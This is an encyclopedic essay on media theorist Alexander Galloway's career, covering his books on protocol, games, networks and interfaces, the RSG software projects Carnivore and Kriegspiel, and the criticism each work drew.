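# Alexander R. Galloway: career, software art and media theory

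## Education, Carnivore and the first book, to 2004

Alexander R. Galloway (born 1974) is an American media theorist and programmer who teaches in the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication at New York University (NYU). He writes on computer networks, video games and the philosophy of the digital. He helped found the Radical Software Group (RSG), a collective with which he made the surveillance tool Carnivore and the war game Kriegspiel.

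Galloway studied modern culture and media at Brown University and then earned a doctorate in literature at Duke University, according to the American Academy in Berlin. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Alexander R. Galloway* dates the doctorate to 2001. The Marxist critic Fredric Jameson and the political theorist Michael Hardt sat on his thesis committee.

Before NYU he also worked for six years at Rhizome, a New York organisation and website for art made with computers and networks, where he was director of content and technology. In the acknowledgments of *Protocol* (2004), Galloway credits Rhizome and his partner there, Mark Tribe, with his technical training, from databases and web applications to Linux administration. The book grew out of a short text he wrote for a 1997 exhibition, "Digital Studies". He joined the NYU faculty in 2002, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Alexander Galloway*.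 He was an assistant professor of media ecology when *Protocol* came out, was still an associate professor after his 2012 book *The Interface Effect*, and became a full professor in 2014.

### The argument of *Protocol*

*Protocol: How Control Exists After Decentralization* (MIT Press, 2004) grew directly out of the Duke thesis. In it, Galloway argues that control on the internet works through protocols, the technical rules that machines must follow to exchange data. He was opposing a view then common among critics, that the internet escapes control because it has no central command. Engineers set out most of the internet's protocols in public memoranda called Requests for Comments, and Galloway read these closely, as a critic might read a novel or a film. He acknowledges that he is an amateur in computer science and that his formal training is in critical theory.

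The historical frame comes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, particularly his five-page essay "Postscript on Control Societies", which extends a sequence he found in Michel Foucault's work. In a sovereign society, a ruler commands directly and punishes with violence. A disciplinary society, the kind that took hold after the French Revolution, confines people in places such as prisons and factories, and its members learn to police themselves. Deleuze thought a third form, the control society, was replacing the disciplinary one. People in a control society move about more freely, but continuous regulation of flows and access determines where they can go and what they can reach. For example, someone with an electronic door card can walk through a building unescorted, but the card may one day stop opening a particular door.

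Deleuze paired the first society with levers and clocks, the second with steam and combustion engines, and the third with computers. Galloway adds a network shape to each pair, borrowing the shapes from Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer who described them in 1964. A centralised network has one hub that every other point connects to, such as the American court system, where appeals run up to a single Supreme Court. A decentralised network has several hubs, like an airline's routes. A distributed network has no hubs, and any point may connect to any other, as cities do on the interstate highways. Galloway places decentralisation in the disciplinary age and argues that distribution has succeeded it, which explains the "after" in the book's subtitle. But he calls such periodisation "at best" a mind game and grants that all three kinds of society existed side by side in the United States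 for much of the twentieth century.

### What happens when a web page loads

The technical core of the book is a contrast between two sets of protocols, and both come into play each time someone opens a web page. Suppose a reader types www.rhizome.org into a browser. The network delivers data to numbers, in this case 206.252.131.211, so the computer must first find the number that belongs to the name. It does this through the Domain Name System (DNS), which Paul Mockapetris designed in the early 1980s to replace a single reference file kept at the Stanford Research Institute. DNS has the form of an upside-down tree, and the lookup reads the name from right to left:

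1. The computer sends a request to one of the root servers at the top of the tree, which directs it to the server responsible for "org".
2. The "org" server directs it to the server responsible for "rhizome".
3. The "rhizome" server returns the number of the machine called "www".

Each server has authority only over the zone immediately below it and delegates the rest. But every name on a branch depends on the servers above it.

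Once it has the number, the computer uses TCP/IP, a pair of protocols that carry the data. TCP connects the two computers as equals through an exchange of three short messages: a request to synchronise, an acknowledgement that includes a request in return, and a final acknowledgement. The page then travels in small units called packets, which IP passes from machine to machine. Each machine along the way records only which neighbour lies in roughly the right direction, not the whole route, and passes the packet on. In Galloway's example, a message from New York to Seattle goes through Chicago; if Chicago fails, New York sends it through Louisville. Every packet also carries a number that drops by one at each hop, and the packet is deleted when the number reaches zero, so that stray packets do not circulate for ever. TCP checks what has arrived and has any missing pieces sent again.

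Galloway concludes that the internet combines two opposed machines: TCP/IP, which spreads control out to autonomous points, and DNS, which gathers it into a strict hierarchy. Nearly all web traffic has to go through DNS before it can use TCP/IP, so whoever manages a branch of the DNS tree can switch off everything beneath it. When the American retailer eToys sued the Swiss art group Etoy in 1999, a court could have made the artists' site unreachable during the case by removing "etoy.com" from the system. Galloway writes that a change to the root servers could remove China from the internet within twenty-four hours.

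Another of Galloway's cases fits less well. The Thing, a small New York internet provider, had hosted some of Etoy's material, and the telecommunications company that supplied its connection took the whole server offline. Galloway presents this as a similar incident, but the company did not need the domain name system to do it because it owned the line.

The hierarchy of names is probably the weaker half of the argument. The other half concerns TCP/IP, which has no central authority. A computer may contact any other computer on the internet, but only if it arranges its data as the protocols require. A machine that departs from them isn't punished, but it can't connect. Galloway explains this kind of control with two streets where drivers go too fast. Residents of one put up speed-limit signs and ask for police patrols, while residents of the other install speed bumps. He says the bumps are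 the true counterpart of protocol, though many people would pick the signs and police radar as the modern, technological form of control. A driver can ignore a sign, but a bump changes the road so that the driver wants to slow down.

This is how a network without a centre can still be, in his words, "highly controlled". The control lies in the conditions for taking part, which are the same at every point of the network. These conditions mostly do not depend on content, so IP carries a love letter and a virus in the same way. This sort of control does not help a censor stop a particular message. When Galloway calls the internet the most highly controlled mass medium yet known, he means that its users must conform in how they communicate, but he has not shown that anyone decides what they communicate.

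Galloway calls protocol "dangerous", Foucault's word, rather than good or bad, and thinks protocological control is an improvement on earlier forms of control. Since refusing the protocols means leaving the network, he advises opponents to work through them. He thinks the best tactical response is "hypertrophy", which means pushing a technology further than its makers intended, until it becomes open to change. In the conclusion, he predicted that a commercial company would replace TCP/IP with its own product, and thought Microsoft likely to do so "very soon". That had not happened seventeen years later, when Emerson (2021), in *The Net Has Never Been Neutral*, described TCP/IP as the very basis of the internet and counted *Protocol* among the few works that examine the biases built into it.

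### Who controls the protocols?

The artist and writer Curt Cloninger raised a serious objection within months of publication, in a long and mostly admiring review on Rhizome's site, *even better than the [ethe]real thing* (2004). He agreed that the internet combines anarchy with a rigid form of control but thought Galloway had put the control in the wrong place. A domain name is a memory aid, and anyone who knows a server's number can reach it without the name. DNS therefore makes access easier, whereas a protocol in Galloway's sense is supposed to permit or forbid it. Cloninger thought the real control lies with the small community of engineers who write the standards. He saw them as well-meaning but human, and as standing outside the system of rules they make.

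The objection is strongest against the example of China. Deleting the country's entry from the root would break names ending in ".cn", but the machines would keep their IP addresses and could still exchange packets with anyone who knew them. The distinction between names and addresses matters less to ordinary users than Cloninger suggests, because few people know any site's address. Many websites also share one address, so a server often needs the name to find the right page. Whoever controls the names therefore has real power over what most people can reach, but can't expel a country from the network.

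Galloway did not answer in the discussion below the review, but *Protocol* contains part of a reply. One chapter covers the bodies that set standards, and the conclusion discusses a remark by Galloway's colleague Patrick Feng, who likened the making of core protocols to constitutional law. Galloway adds that whoever has power over their creation has power over a very broad area. This is hard to reconcile with his claim, among the theses at the end of the book, that protocol operates "largely outside institutional, governmental, and corporate power". If a committee can rewrite the rule that every machine must follow, it exercises power through that rule, and an account of control on the internet has to include who sits on the committee and how they got there. Cloninger's point therefore does not refute Galloway's account of how protocol works, but it shows that he needed to say more about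 the people behind it.

Cloninger also criticized the chapter in which Galloway extends the idea of protocol from machines to living bodies. Galloway treats life as something that can be coded and managed like information, using DNA as his main example. Cloninger objected that this works only by defining "life" so loosely that computers qualify. Galloway's argument about networks does not depend on that chapter.

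### Carnivore

While he was working on these ideas, Galloway was also writing software that reads the packets themselves. It took its name, Carnivore, from an FBI surveillance system. InternetNews' *Carnivore Devours More Than It Lets On* recounts that the public learned on 11 July 2000 about the FBI system, which the bureau could install at an internet provider under a court order to monitor traffic. *Independent Review of the Carnivore System* (Smith, Perrit and colleagues, 2000), an outside study commissioned by the Department of Justice, described how it worked. A one-way tap copied all the traffic on one stretch of the provider's network to an ordinary computer, usually without a keyboard or screen. Software on that computer discarded whatever did not match its filters and recorded the rest, either in full or as addresses only. Agents changed the settings and collected the results over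 a telephone line.

Smith and colleagues found that the system, used correctly under an order for full interception, gave investigators no more than the order allowed. They also found that a single setting could make it collect all TCP traffic, that every operator logged in as "administrator", and that the system did not record who had done what.

The technique behind the FBI's software was already publicly known. In September 2000 a programmer named Robert Graham released an imitation called Altivore, partly to poke fun at the agency, and told Salon (2000) that the technology was "actually pretty simple" and amounted to sniffing.

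Packet sniffing means reading the packets that pass over a shared network, including those addressed to others. In *How We Made Our Own “Carnivore”*, Galloway (2002) explains how the origins of Ethernet, the most common way of linking computers within a building, made this possible. In the early 1970s, engineers at the University of Hawaii used radio to connect campuses on different islands. Every station broadcast to all the others, and each picked out the messages meant for it. Ethernet kept this design but used cables. Every packet on a shared cable reaches every machine, and a machine normally ignores packets addressed to others. Software can switch a machine to "promiscuous" mode, in which it accepts every packet and can read other users' unencrypted email and web traffic. Networks that use switches largely prevent this because they send each packet only towards its addressee.

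Rhizome's *Carnivore* describes RSG's version as having two parts. A server program sniffs the local network and sends out the captured data as a continuous stream. Any number of client programs, each by a different artist, connect to the stream and turn it into something to see or hear. Because of this division, artists could make their pieces without writing a sniffer, and many artists could interpret the same network's traffic at once.

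Galloway says that RSG had been developing the software since January 2001 and announced its release on 1 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Rhizome's archive gives 11 November 2001, possibly the date of its own entry. RSG's founding date is also uncertain. Archive of Digital Art's *Alexander R. Galloway* gives 2002, which is too late if the group released software in autumn 2001. The first version ran on Linux. According to the longer text of Galloway's essay, Rhizome's *How We Made Our Own "Carnivore"*, RSG tested it in Rhizome's offices in Manhattan, and then at the Princeton Art Museum and the New Museum in New York. A Windows version, Carnivore Personal Edition, followed on 6 April 2002 and made the project available to people with an ordinary PC.

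The best record of the clients at work comes from early February 2002, when the World Economic Forum met in New York and several groups of activists and artists used the Eyebeam media art centre as a base. RSG ran Carnivore on the building's network for about three days and published the results in *Trigger Words #2 (a Carnivore Client)* (2002), styled as a sales brochure. The Trigger Words client counted how often certain sensitive words passed over the network. "Anarchy" came up 3 times, "freedom" 64, "hate" 75 and "hope" 138. The most frequent word was "meta", with 2,226 hits, and "keywords" was not far below. Web designers put both terms in the hidden code of a page. The program matched strings of letters wherever they occurred and could not distinguish what a person had written from what a browser had fetched. The figures are therefore close to worthless as evidence about the activists,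 but they are a rather good demonstration of what a list of suspicious words can and cannot reveal.

Mark Napier, a New York artist, made the other client in use that weekend, Black and White. RSG reported that it had measured the truth of the activists' data and found it 37 per cent true and 63 per cent false. This is presumably a joke about binary code, in which programmers treat 1 as true and 0 as false. Other artists made clients that looked less like reports, turning traffic into animation, sound and three-dimensional worlds. In 2002 the project won the Golden Nica, the top award of the Prix Ars Electronica in Linz, in the Net Vision category. Ars Electronica's *Carnivore* (2002) lists Black and White alongside Fuel, by Scott Snibbe, and amalgamatmosphere, by Joshua Davis, Branden Hall and Shapeshifter.

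Carnivore puts the advice in *Protocol* into practice. Galloway wanted to give everyone the same power as the FBI's system, rather than campaign against it or try to jam it. He called his aim "greater surveillance saturation within culture", and described the bureau's version as "crippled by legal and ethical limitations" that RSG did not want to copy. The joke is awkward because those limitations were the court order and the filter, which protected people the FBI had no legitimate reason to watch.

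A program that reads other people's packets can also read their passwords and credit card numbers. *Carnivore*, a short notice on the artist Mark Amerika's website, reports that Galloway admitted this and urged users to behave honestly. The notice compares him to a virus writer and raises the question of whether he would share the blame for a crime committed with his software. Urging users to be honest does not answer that question. Galloway's own essay contains a better defence, which is that system administrators and hackers had used such tools for decades, so thieves could already get them without his art project.

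In an interview recorded at Ars Electronica in 2002, Galloway asked, *Is it an invasion of privacy if you carry out surveillance on yourself?* (2006). The answer is plainly no for someone who runs Carnivore alone at home. At Eyebeam, however, the traffic belonged to six visiting groups. RSG boasted of monitoring all of it but did not state whether the groups had agreed.

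## Books on games, networks and interfaces, 2006 to 2013

Galloway's second book, *Gaming: Essays on Algorithmic Culture* (University of Minnesota Press, 2006), moved from computer networks to video games, whose players also must learn and follow rules set in software. He treats a game as software first and play second, and writes that Dope Wars, a game about dealing drugs, has more in common with the finance program Quicken than with chess.

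### *Gaming* and the four kinds of action

The opening essay, *Gamic Action, Four Moments*, starts from the premise that photographs are images, films are moving images and video games are actions. A game exists only while someone plays and a machine runs the code, whereas a film is complete before anyone watches it. Galloway means action literally, as thumbs pressing buttons, bits changing in the hardware and pixels turning on and off. He avoids the word "interactive" because it suggests the theory that audiences bring their own interpretations to a work.

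He sorts these actions in two ways. They may belong to the player, whom he calls the "operator", or to the machine. They may also happen inside the game's fictional world or outside it, for which he borrows the terms "diegetic" and "nondiegetic" from film theory. This gives a grid of four kinds of action:

| | Inside the fictional world | Outside the fictional world |
|---|---|---|
| **Player** | Running, jumping, opening a door, shooting a robot in Berzerk | Pressing Pause, saving, cheating, choosing weapons from a menu |
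| **Machine** | Rain falling and trees stirring in Shenmue while nobody plays | "Game over", the score display, a crash, network lag |

Galloway considers players' actions outside a game's fiction the most politically significant. In strategy games such as Warcraft III and role-playing games such as Final Fantasy X, much of the play consists of adjusting settings and statistics. He connects this with work in an information economy, where "to live today is to know how to use menus". He models this reading on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's essay on Balinese cockfights, which Geertz interpreted as an enactment of village rank. Geertz had lived among the people who held the fights, but Galloway interprets only the games themselves and offers no evidence that players find them anything like work.

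Galloway finds the machine's actions outside the fiction the most theoretically interesting, because they can break the illusion or strengthen it. In Metal Gear Solid, a villain called Psycho Mantis claims to read minds. The game scans the console's memory card and has him comment on other games the player owns. To beat him, the player must move the controller to the console's other socket, a physical act that the story explains.

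The PopMatters reviewer of *Essays on Algorithmic Culture* found the distinctions arbitrary. Galloway assigns winning Metroid Prime to the player and losing it to the machine, yet a player who falls into lava in a Mario game has surely contributed to the loss. Galloway calls the split between player and machine "completely artificial" and the scheme provisional. The line between what is inside and outside the fiction is not firm either. Characters pick up health packs in the fictional world, but he classes the packs as outside it because of what they do. The grid works better as a checklist than as a classification. It brings pauses, cheats and lag into the study of games, whereas earlier theorists of play had treated cheating as a threat to play and said little about the machine.

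A later essay in the book, "Allegories of Control", is about Civilization, a strategy series by the American designer Sid Meier in which the player leads a people from antiquity to modern times. Galloway thinks it is superficial to object to the game's picture of history as conquest and technical progress. A programmer must turn everything in the game into variables, and a player wins by learning how they affect one another. He concludes that the game is about the absence of history, with mathematical models in its place. It also lets players see and handle the kind of control that Deleuze described, which a film would tend to conceal. Tom Apperley and Adam Chapman, who study history in games, have criticised this conclusion. Written history also selects and simplifies, and a crude model of the past may still be history, even if it is bad history.

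### *The Exploit*

*Protocol* had described tight control in networks without a centre. In *The Exploit* (2007), Galloway and Eugene Thacker, a media theorist who had written on biotechnology, widened the argument to "any system of interrelationality", including gene expression and the spread of disease.

Galloway and Thacker were opposing the belief that networks are inherently egalitarian. In the interview *The Question of Interface* (Galloway and Salemy, 2013), Galloway later called the reasoning behind that belief the "chaos fallacy": people equate power with hierarchy, so they expect power to disappear when the hierarchy does. Galloway and Thacker argue that a distributed network admits almost anyone who follows its protocols but sorts and regulates them once they are inside, so open admission does not bring equal treatment. They also point out that the United States military, which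 is not egalitarian, was reorganising itself around networks.

Galloway and Thacker use graph theory, the mathematics of points ("nodes") and the lines between them ("edges"), for part of their case. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. Since every edge has two ends, the degrees in a finite graph add up to twice the number of edges. Their example is a square, which has four corners of degree two and four sides, so the sum is 8, or 2 × 4. They use these measures to describe the network shapes that Baran had drawn. Where a few hubs hold most of the connections, there are about as many edges as nodes. Where all nodes have roughly the same degree, they write, edges far outnumber nodes. That doesn't follow, because edges outnumber nodes only if the average degree is above two. The nodes in their own square have equal degrees, yet it has exactly as many edges as nodes.

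The slip does little harm, because they go on to argue that graph theory is only a beginning. A graph shows a network at one moment, so it misses how the network changes, and it shows only one pattern of connection where several exist together. A file-sharing network may be technically distributed, but it is also a community of users, a way of moving goods and an object of copyright law. Each of these has a different pattern of connection, and the patterns can conflict. This is probably the book's best argument against the egalitarian view, because equality in the technical pattern is very little evidence of equality in the others.

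Hackers call a program that takes advantage of a flaw in a system an "exploit". Galloway and Thacker apply the term to politics. Their activist looks for a weakness in how a network already works and uses it to force a change, rather than leaving the network or trying to overpower it. A computer virus similarly spreads through the connections and common software that make a network useful. Galloway and Thacker concede that such misuse of a protocol can be politically ambiguous. The definition fits a fraudster as well as a protester, and choosing between them requires some other criterion. They also call for a new form of organisation that would have the same advantage over networks as networks have over hierarchies, but leave its invention to others.

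Spinuzzi, who has written a book of his own on networks, thought *The Exploit* incoherent in places because it runs together three meanings of the word:

- In network analysis, a network is a way of describing something as nodes and links. An analyst can describe anything like this, including a strict hierarchy.
- A networked organisation is a real type of organisation, with decentralised control, such as al-Qaeda.
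- A sociotechnical network is a unit of people and things that a theorist studies together, such as a blind man, his cane and the kerb he taps.

The criticism seriously weakens the book's main question, which is what principle of political control holds a network together. If "network" is only a method of description, an army and a commune are both networks, and the same principle need not hold both together. Galloway and Thacker chose their broad definition to undo the division between the biological and the technical, but the term is still ambiguous. Their narrower claim about computer networks still holds, because it rests on protocols that Galloway had already described.

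### Kriegspiel

In 2008 RSG released Kriegspiel, a computer version of a board game by Guy Debord (1931–1994). Debord was a French Marxist writer and filmmaker and the leading figure in the Situationist International, a group of radical artists and writers closely linked to the Paris uprising of May 1968. He began working on the game in the 1950s and produced a few metal copies in 1977. Galloway set out the rules in *The Game of War* (2008) and *Debord's Nostalgic Algorithm* (2009).

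Two armies, North and South, fight on a board of 20 by 25 squares. Each has nine infantry, four cavalry, two artillery and two transmission units, and two arsenals that cannot move. In a turn, a player moves up to five units by one or two squares each and then makes a single attack. The attacker adds up the strength of all the units in range of the target and subtracts the combined strength of the units defending it. The target holds if the result is zero or less, and is destroyed if it is two or more.

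Communication sets the game apart from chess. Straight lines run out from each arsenal in all eight directions, and a transmission unit standing on a line relays it. A unit can move or fight only if it stands on a line or next to a friendly unit that is in communication. No piece represents the lines, so the players have to picture them. A player wins by destroying either all the enemy's combat units or both its arsenals. Galloway worked out that a player can also win by destroying both enemy transmission units while every enemy combat unit is out of communication, which Debord's rulebook omits.

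The game is an odd choice for a programmer whose criticism draws on Marx. Galloway notes how tame it looks beside Debord's other work, with "no cobblestones, and no beach" and nothing about overthrowing society. Debord modelled it on eighteenth-century warfare while armed groups in Italy were fighting the state. Galloway considers several explanations, including a loss of radical zeal and a simple wish to train militants. The one he develops furthest concerns the game's lines of communication. He calls the game "chess with networks" and reads it as a picture of the information society forming around Debord in the 1970s. He grants that this reading is sympathetic and "perhaps tenuous". Military supply lines are far older than computers, and Debord's stated subject was war.

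Galloway also had a methodological reason for rebuilding the game. In NYU Steinhardt's *Media History Told Through Code*, he explains that he finds forgotten software, in a sense loose enough to include board games, and rebuilds it to run on current machines. He thinks building something reveals features that reading about it does not. In 1987 Debord and his wife, Alice Becker-Ho, published a book recording a complete match between them. While working on the game, Galloway, with help from others, found six illegal moves in that match, all made by South, the losing side. In one, an infantry unit moves two squares when the rules allow one. In the other five, a unit moves although it has lost communication.

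The book does not state who played which side. Galloway argues that Debord played South, although the game's inventor might be expected to know the rules better and therefore to have played North. South favours cross-shaped and ladder-shaped formations, which make the best use of the rules because strength travels in straight lines. The same shapes appear in Debord's diagrams for the rulebook, and North does not use them. Galloway compares Debord to a skilled programmer who understands an algorithm but overlooks bugs in it. The argument is ingenious, but it rests on one match, and Becker-Ho had played the game with her husband and could have picked up his formations.

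The essay drew a furious reply, *Professor Galloway's Latest Stupidities*, from NOT BORED! (2009), a publication sympathetic to Debord. The reply listed factual errors, some of them obvious. For example, Galloway had called Floriana Lebovici the daughter of Debord's publisher, when she was his wife. The larger complaint was that Galloway had shown Debord playing with toy soldiers while the Red Brigades, an Italian militant group, held the politician Aldo Moro captive in 1978. But Debord had written to a friend about the kidnapping on 21 April, before Moro's death, and correctly predicted that Moro would not come out alive. Galloway mentions that letter but also writes that Debord "finally" addressed the subject in 1979. The second statement contradicts the first and is wrong, yet his contrast between the militant and the idle games-player depends on it.

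In the spring of 2008, Becker-Ho's lawyer demanded that Galloway stop distributing the Kriegspiel software, saying that it infringed the estate's copyright. Foster (2008), in *Defending the Property of an Anti-Property Marxist Scholar*, a report for the Chronicle of Higher Education, quoted Galloway's denial and found that NYU had received a similar letter. Wendy Seltzer, a legal scholar then at Harvard, told Foster that the estate was overreaching, because copyright protects a game's expression but not its idea. Columbia University's Buell Center was exhibiting Kriegspiel beside one of Debord's metal sets. According to Diagonal Thoughts' *La Lutte Finale*, it complied with a request to "suppress any connection with the work of Guy Debord" in its display of the program.

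Many commentators enjoyed the irony of the demand, since the Situationists had let anyone reprint their texts and "Abolish copyright" had been a slogan of May 1968. But the curator Caitlin Jones pointed out in Rhizome's *Game(s) of War* that Debord had set up a company to publish the game and hoped that it might sell like Monopoly and pay off his publisher's debts. His views on copying political texts are therefore a poor guide to what he wanted for the game. When Jones wrote, Kriegspiel was still online and RSG had received no further demands.

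In his notes in Rhizome's *Kriegspiel* (2008), Galloway explains that the program had no single-player mode because Debord meant people to learn strategy against real opponents. A later version, which Galloway rewrote from scratch for the App Store in 49,189 lines of code, has one. RSG's *History of the Game* calls the computer opponent "Debord AI" and describes it as rudimentary. Galloway began with brute force, the method of trying every possible move and picking the best, but soon ran into its limits, probably because there were too many combinations to try. There are 6,188 ways to choose five units out of seventeen, and if each could step to any of eight neighbouring squares, a single turn would offer about 200 million combinations.

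### *The Interface Effect*

Galloway next worked with Jason E. Smith to translate *Introduction to Civil War* (Semiotext(e), 2010) by Tiqqun, an anonymous French ultra-left collective strongly influenced by the Situationists.

In *The Interface Effect* (Polity, 2012), Galloway returned to the computer. The word "interface" usually means a screen or a keyboard, but he uses it for what happens at a threshold where one thing passes into another or affects it. A doorway, a painting or a television programme can work as an interface. He calls it an "effect" because he is studying a process of mediation, and the hardware matters only as the place where that process occurs. Galloway and Salemy discuss the example of data. Unstructured data have no interface. Once someone structures them, they stand in relation to something, and Galloway then calls them information.

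In one chapter, Galloway analyses the American television thriller *24*, about the counter-terrorism agent Jack Bauer. McKenzie Wark, a media theorist at the New School in New York, summarises the chapter in Public Seminar's *On Galloway* (2015). Bauer gets round the rules of machines and institutions like a hacker, always short of time. Interrogation on the show is a way of extracting information, and Galloway writes that "the body is a database, torture a query algorithm". He finds the show's politics in its editing and plot rather than in its characters' opinions. The editing and plot present the world as something to search quickly, with national security as the excuse for whatever the search requires.

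Salemy, a curator and critic, asked whether any line remains between interfaces and everything else, given that program code also mediates between a programmer and a machine. Galloway answered that it is "interfaces all the way down" and that the lines are more or less arbitrary. This is consistent, but if almost everything is an interface, calling *24* one tells us little, and any insight has to come from his particular reading of the show. Galloway admitted that the book points to new questions more than it answers them.

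The book closed a trilogy that he called "Allegories of Control", after *Protocol* and *Gaming*. *The Exploit* is not part of the series. Across the three books, Galloway treats the form of network standards, then games, then interfaces as an allegory of the control society. He grew more pessimistic over the course of the trilogy. He told Salemy that he had once seen more liberating potential in Deleuze, whose readers often celebrated networks as an escape from power, and that he now placed such networks "at the very heart of organization and control".

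### *Excommunication* and the "New York School"

*Excommunication: Three Inquiries in Media and Mediation* (University of Chicago Press, 2013) consists of three essays, by Galloway, Thacker and Wark. Galloway, Thacker and Wark, in *Excommunication*, share the idea that communication always involves the possibility of its own failure or refusal, as in a message that there will be no more messages. From there they go separate ways:

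- Galloway describes three kinds of mediation through figures from Greek myth. Hermes, the messenger god, stands for exchange, which calls for interpretation. Iris, the goddess of the rainbow, stands for illumination, in which a thing seems immediately present. The Furies, who hunt in a pack, stand for the network.
- Thacker turns to horror fiction and medieval mysticism for cases in which people make contact with something that remains inaccessible to them.
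- Wark takes up the Furies and the history of heresy, and argues for a critical theory that breaks with both media theory and the traditional left.

Galloway thinks that interpretation, which he associates with Hermes, is in crisis. He asks why anyone would interpret a painting when what matters is its price at auction. Marco Deseriis, who reviewed the book for the journal Culture Machine, was unconvinced by the authors' shared search for a condition without media. He considered it more a statement of purpose than a finished work.

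The best-known response was *Hermes on the Hudson*, an essay for the art journal e-flux by the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink (2014). Lovink considered whether the three amounted to a "New York School of Media Theory" and rejected the label. He wrote that a school needs a programme, research money and institutional power, and he could see none of these. The label has stuck to them anyway, often with his essay cited as its source.

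Lovink's main criticism was political. Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013, and Lovink thought media theorists had to confront it. He thought the three writers were using Greek gods to address a small circle of initiates. He also asked how their interest in refusing communication differed from the "counterprotocol" of *The Exploit*, and how anyone could turn either into a workable political programme. The timing excuses some of this, since, as Lovink acknowledged, they wrote before Snowden's disclosures. The question about a programme is fair, and *The Exploit* had left it open six years earlier.

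Lovink also blamed the weakness of media theory partly on theorists who had never learned to code. This doesn't apply to Galloway, who had built a packet sniffer and a multiplayer game. Lovink's other explanation, that companies keep their algorithms secret, applies even to critics who can program. The specifications of TCP/IP were public, but nobody outside Google or Facebook could read the software that ranked search results and posts.

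Wark replied within the month in Public Seminar's *Where Next for Media Theory* (2014), treating Galloway's gods, now four with Aphrodite added, as tools for trying out different forms of theory. Wark argued that scholars had favoured Hermes, and that other ways of writing might do more with the past than add to the archive. Wark thus defended the myths as a spur to new writing but gave no answer on surveillance.

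## Defining the digital and the analog, 2013 to 2025

After the trilogy, Galloway turned from networks to what "digital" means. He had already been teaching philosophy outside the university. In a five-day seminar in New York, he introduced five French philosophers, including Catherine Malabou, Quentin Meillassoux and François Laruelle (Galloway 2011, *French Theory Today*). All three figure in what he wrote next.

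"The Poverty of Philosophy: Realism and Post-Fordism" appeared in the journal Critical Inquiry in the winter of 2013. Post-Fordism is the economy that followed factory mass production and relies on information, services and flexible work. Malabou had asked how people could think about the brain without simply repeating the spirit of capitalism. In the opening, reprinted in Critical Inquiry's *Defining the Digital*, Galloway puts a similar question to Bruno Latour, and more pointedly to Meillassoux and Graham Harman. Meillassoux and Harman belong to speculative realism, a school that aims to describe reality as it is apart from human thought, and Harman calls his own philosophy object-oriented ontology. Galloway asks why their picture of the world has the same structure as the software of big business, by which he means computer networks and also languages such as Java and C++, in which programmers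 build a system out of self-contained "objects".

The resemblance may have a harmless cause. Programmers in these languages distinguish a general class from its particular instances, as philosophers have done since Plato, so they could have borrowed the distinction from philosophy. A shared structure also would not make the philosophy false.

Harman has replied to political critics as a group. In the University of Minnesota Press podcast episode *Architecture and Objects with Graham Harman (Art after Nature 3)*, he rejects the claim that his philosophy has no politics. He thinks that by "politics" such critics mean joining a familiar kind of left that blames capitalism for everything. He grants some truth in their view of capitalism, but he regards the modern left as a product of the modern philosophy he opposes. He addresses his critics' motives but does not explain his philosophy's resemblance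 to software.

### The one divides into two

In *Laruelle: Against the Digital* (University of Minnesota Press, 2014), Galloway looked for the digital within philosophy. Laruelle holds that philosophers always begin by splitting reality in two, for instance into being and particular beings, and he tries to think without making that split. Galloway considers the split digital, though it is made in thought and requires no machine.

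In *From Data to Information*, Galloway adapts the book's passage on the word "data", which is Latin for "things having been given". Anything given stands out as something rather than nothing, so it already has a relation, if only to the fact of its being given. Something wholly immanent, or contained in itself, would have no such relation. He concludes that there are no raw data, because whatever appears already has a form. A year earlier, in his interview with Salemy, he had allowed for unstructured data.

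Galloway had defined the digital before the book, in a 2011 catalogue essay for an art exhibition in Norway, where he wrote that it means "the one divides into two". A reel of film is digital because it has breaks between the frames, but a single frame is not, because its tones vary continuously. Slide rules and grandfather clocks are analog computers. A studio portrait in front of a painted backdrop is digital, with or without a computer, because the viewer sees two incompatible zones in one picture.

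But Galloway also writes that the division requires "only a generic difference". Every picture contains differences, including the single film frame he had just excluded, so on this broad reading almost anything is digital. His later work needed a narrower definition.

### *Uncomputable* and the golden age of analog

*Uncomputable: Play and Politics in the Long Digital Age* (Verso, 2021) collects and reworks essays from 2004 to 2020. Reviewing it for the Los Angeles Review of Books in *Flesh and Affect* (2022), the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai explains that the title's "uncomputable" covers lived experience, intuition, flesh and affect. Galloway thinks that the computable and the uncomputable have produced and stimulated each other since ancient Greece, and does not think computers are steadily driving the uncomputable out.

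One chapter concerns Nils Aall Barricelli, a little-known scientist who studied evolution among numbers in a computer. He wanted to study survival, mutation and adaptation in anything able to reproduce, and he counted numbers among such "symbio-organisms". He was less interested in whether his numbers imitated animals or plants. Galloway investigated the experiment by rebuilding it, as he had done with Debord's game. He translated Barricelli's pseudocode, an outline of a program written for human readers, into a present-day programming language, then debugged it and ran it on his laptop. The case suits his argument because the numbers behave in a lifelike way although every step is a calculation.

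Appadurai admired the book's historical method, by which Galloway traces familiar devices to unexpected ancestors, such as computing to weaving and computer graphics to nineteenth-century photographic sculpture. But he was less convinced by the argument. If the computable has always existed in tension with its opposite, he asked, why does it now seem to be prevailing? He thought that an answer would have to deal with global finance and electricity, and that Galloway could not give one because he hardly looks beyond Europe and the United States. This is a serious gap, since much of the end of the book is about how computation has colonised the world.

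Appadurai also argued that Galloway had chosen the wrong opposite. In his view, an algorithm is a recipe, like one for cooking or weaving, and has no special connection to numbers. He would therefore contrast computation with calculation. For example, he counts finding the shortest path between two points as computation and measuring its length as calculation. This argument is less persuasive, because people also follow recipes when they measure and add, so calculation looks like one kind of computation.

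In "The Golden Age of Analog" (Critical Inquiry, 2022), Galloway argues that the golden age of analog thinking is now, reversing the common story in which an analog past gives way to a digital future. Structuralism and poststructuralism dominated theory while engineers were developing the digital computer, and he considers both digital because they dealt in symbols and the differences between them. Recent scholars care more about sensation, materiality, experience and affect, which he classes as analog.

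In *What Is the Analog?*, an excerpt released in advance, Galloway starts from the Greek. *Logos* means both "word" and "ratio", and both involve combining standard elements, as letters make "cat" and "bat" and whole numbers make 3/4. *Analogos* means "in proportion", and involves comparing particular things that share no such elements. The analog has no alphabet and appears instead in waves, curves and gradients. It can pass between unlike materials, as when electricity becomes sound.

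In the excerpt, Galloway also agrees with the theorist Brian Massumi that Deleuze was a philosopher of the analog. Many people had taken Deleuze for a champion of the digital because his "rhizome", a root system that spreads without a centre, resembles a distributed network. Galloway's reading of Deleuze is persuasive, but it fits awkwardly with the essay's history, because his leading example of an analog thinker wrote his main works in the poststructuralist decades, which Galloway calls digital.

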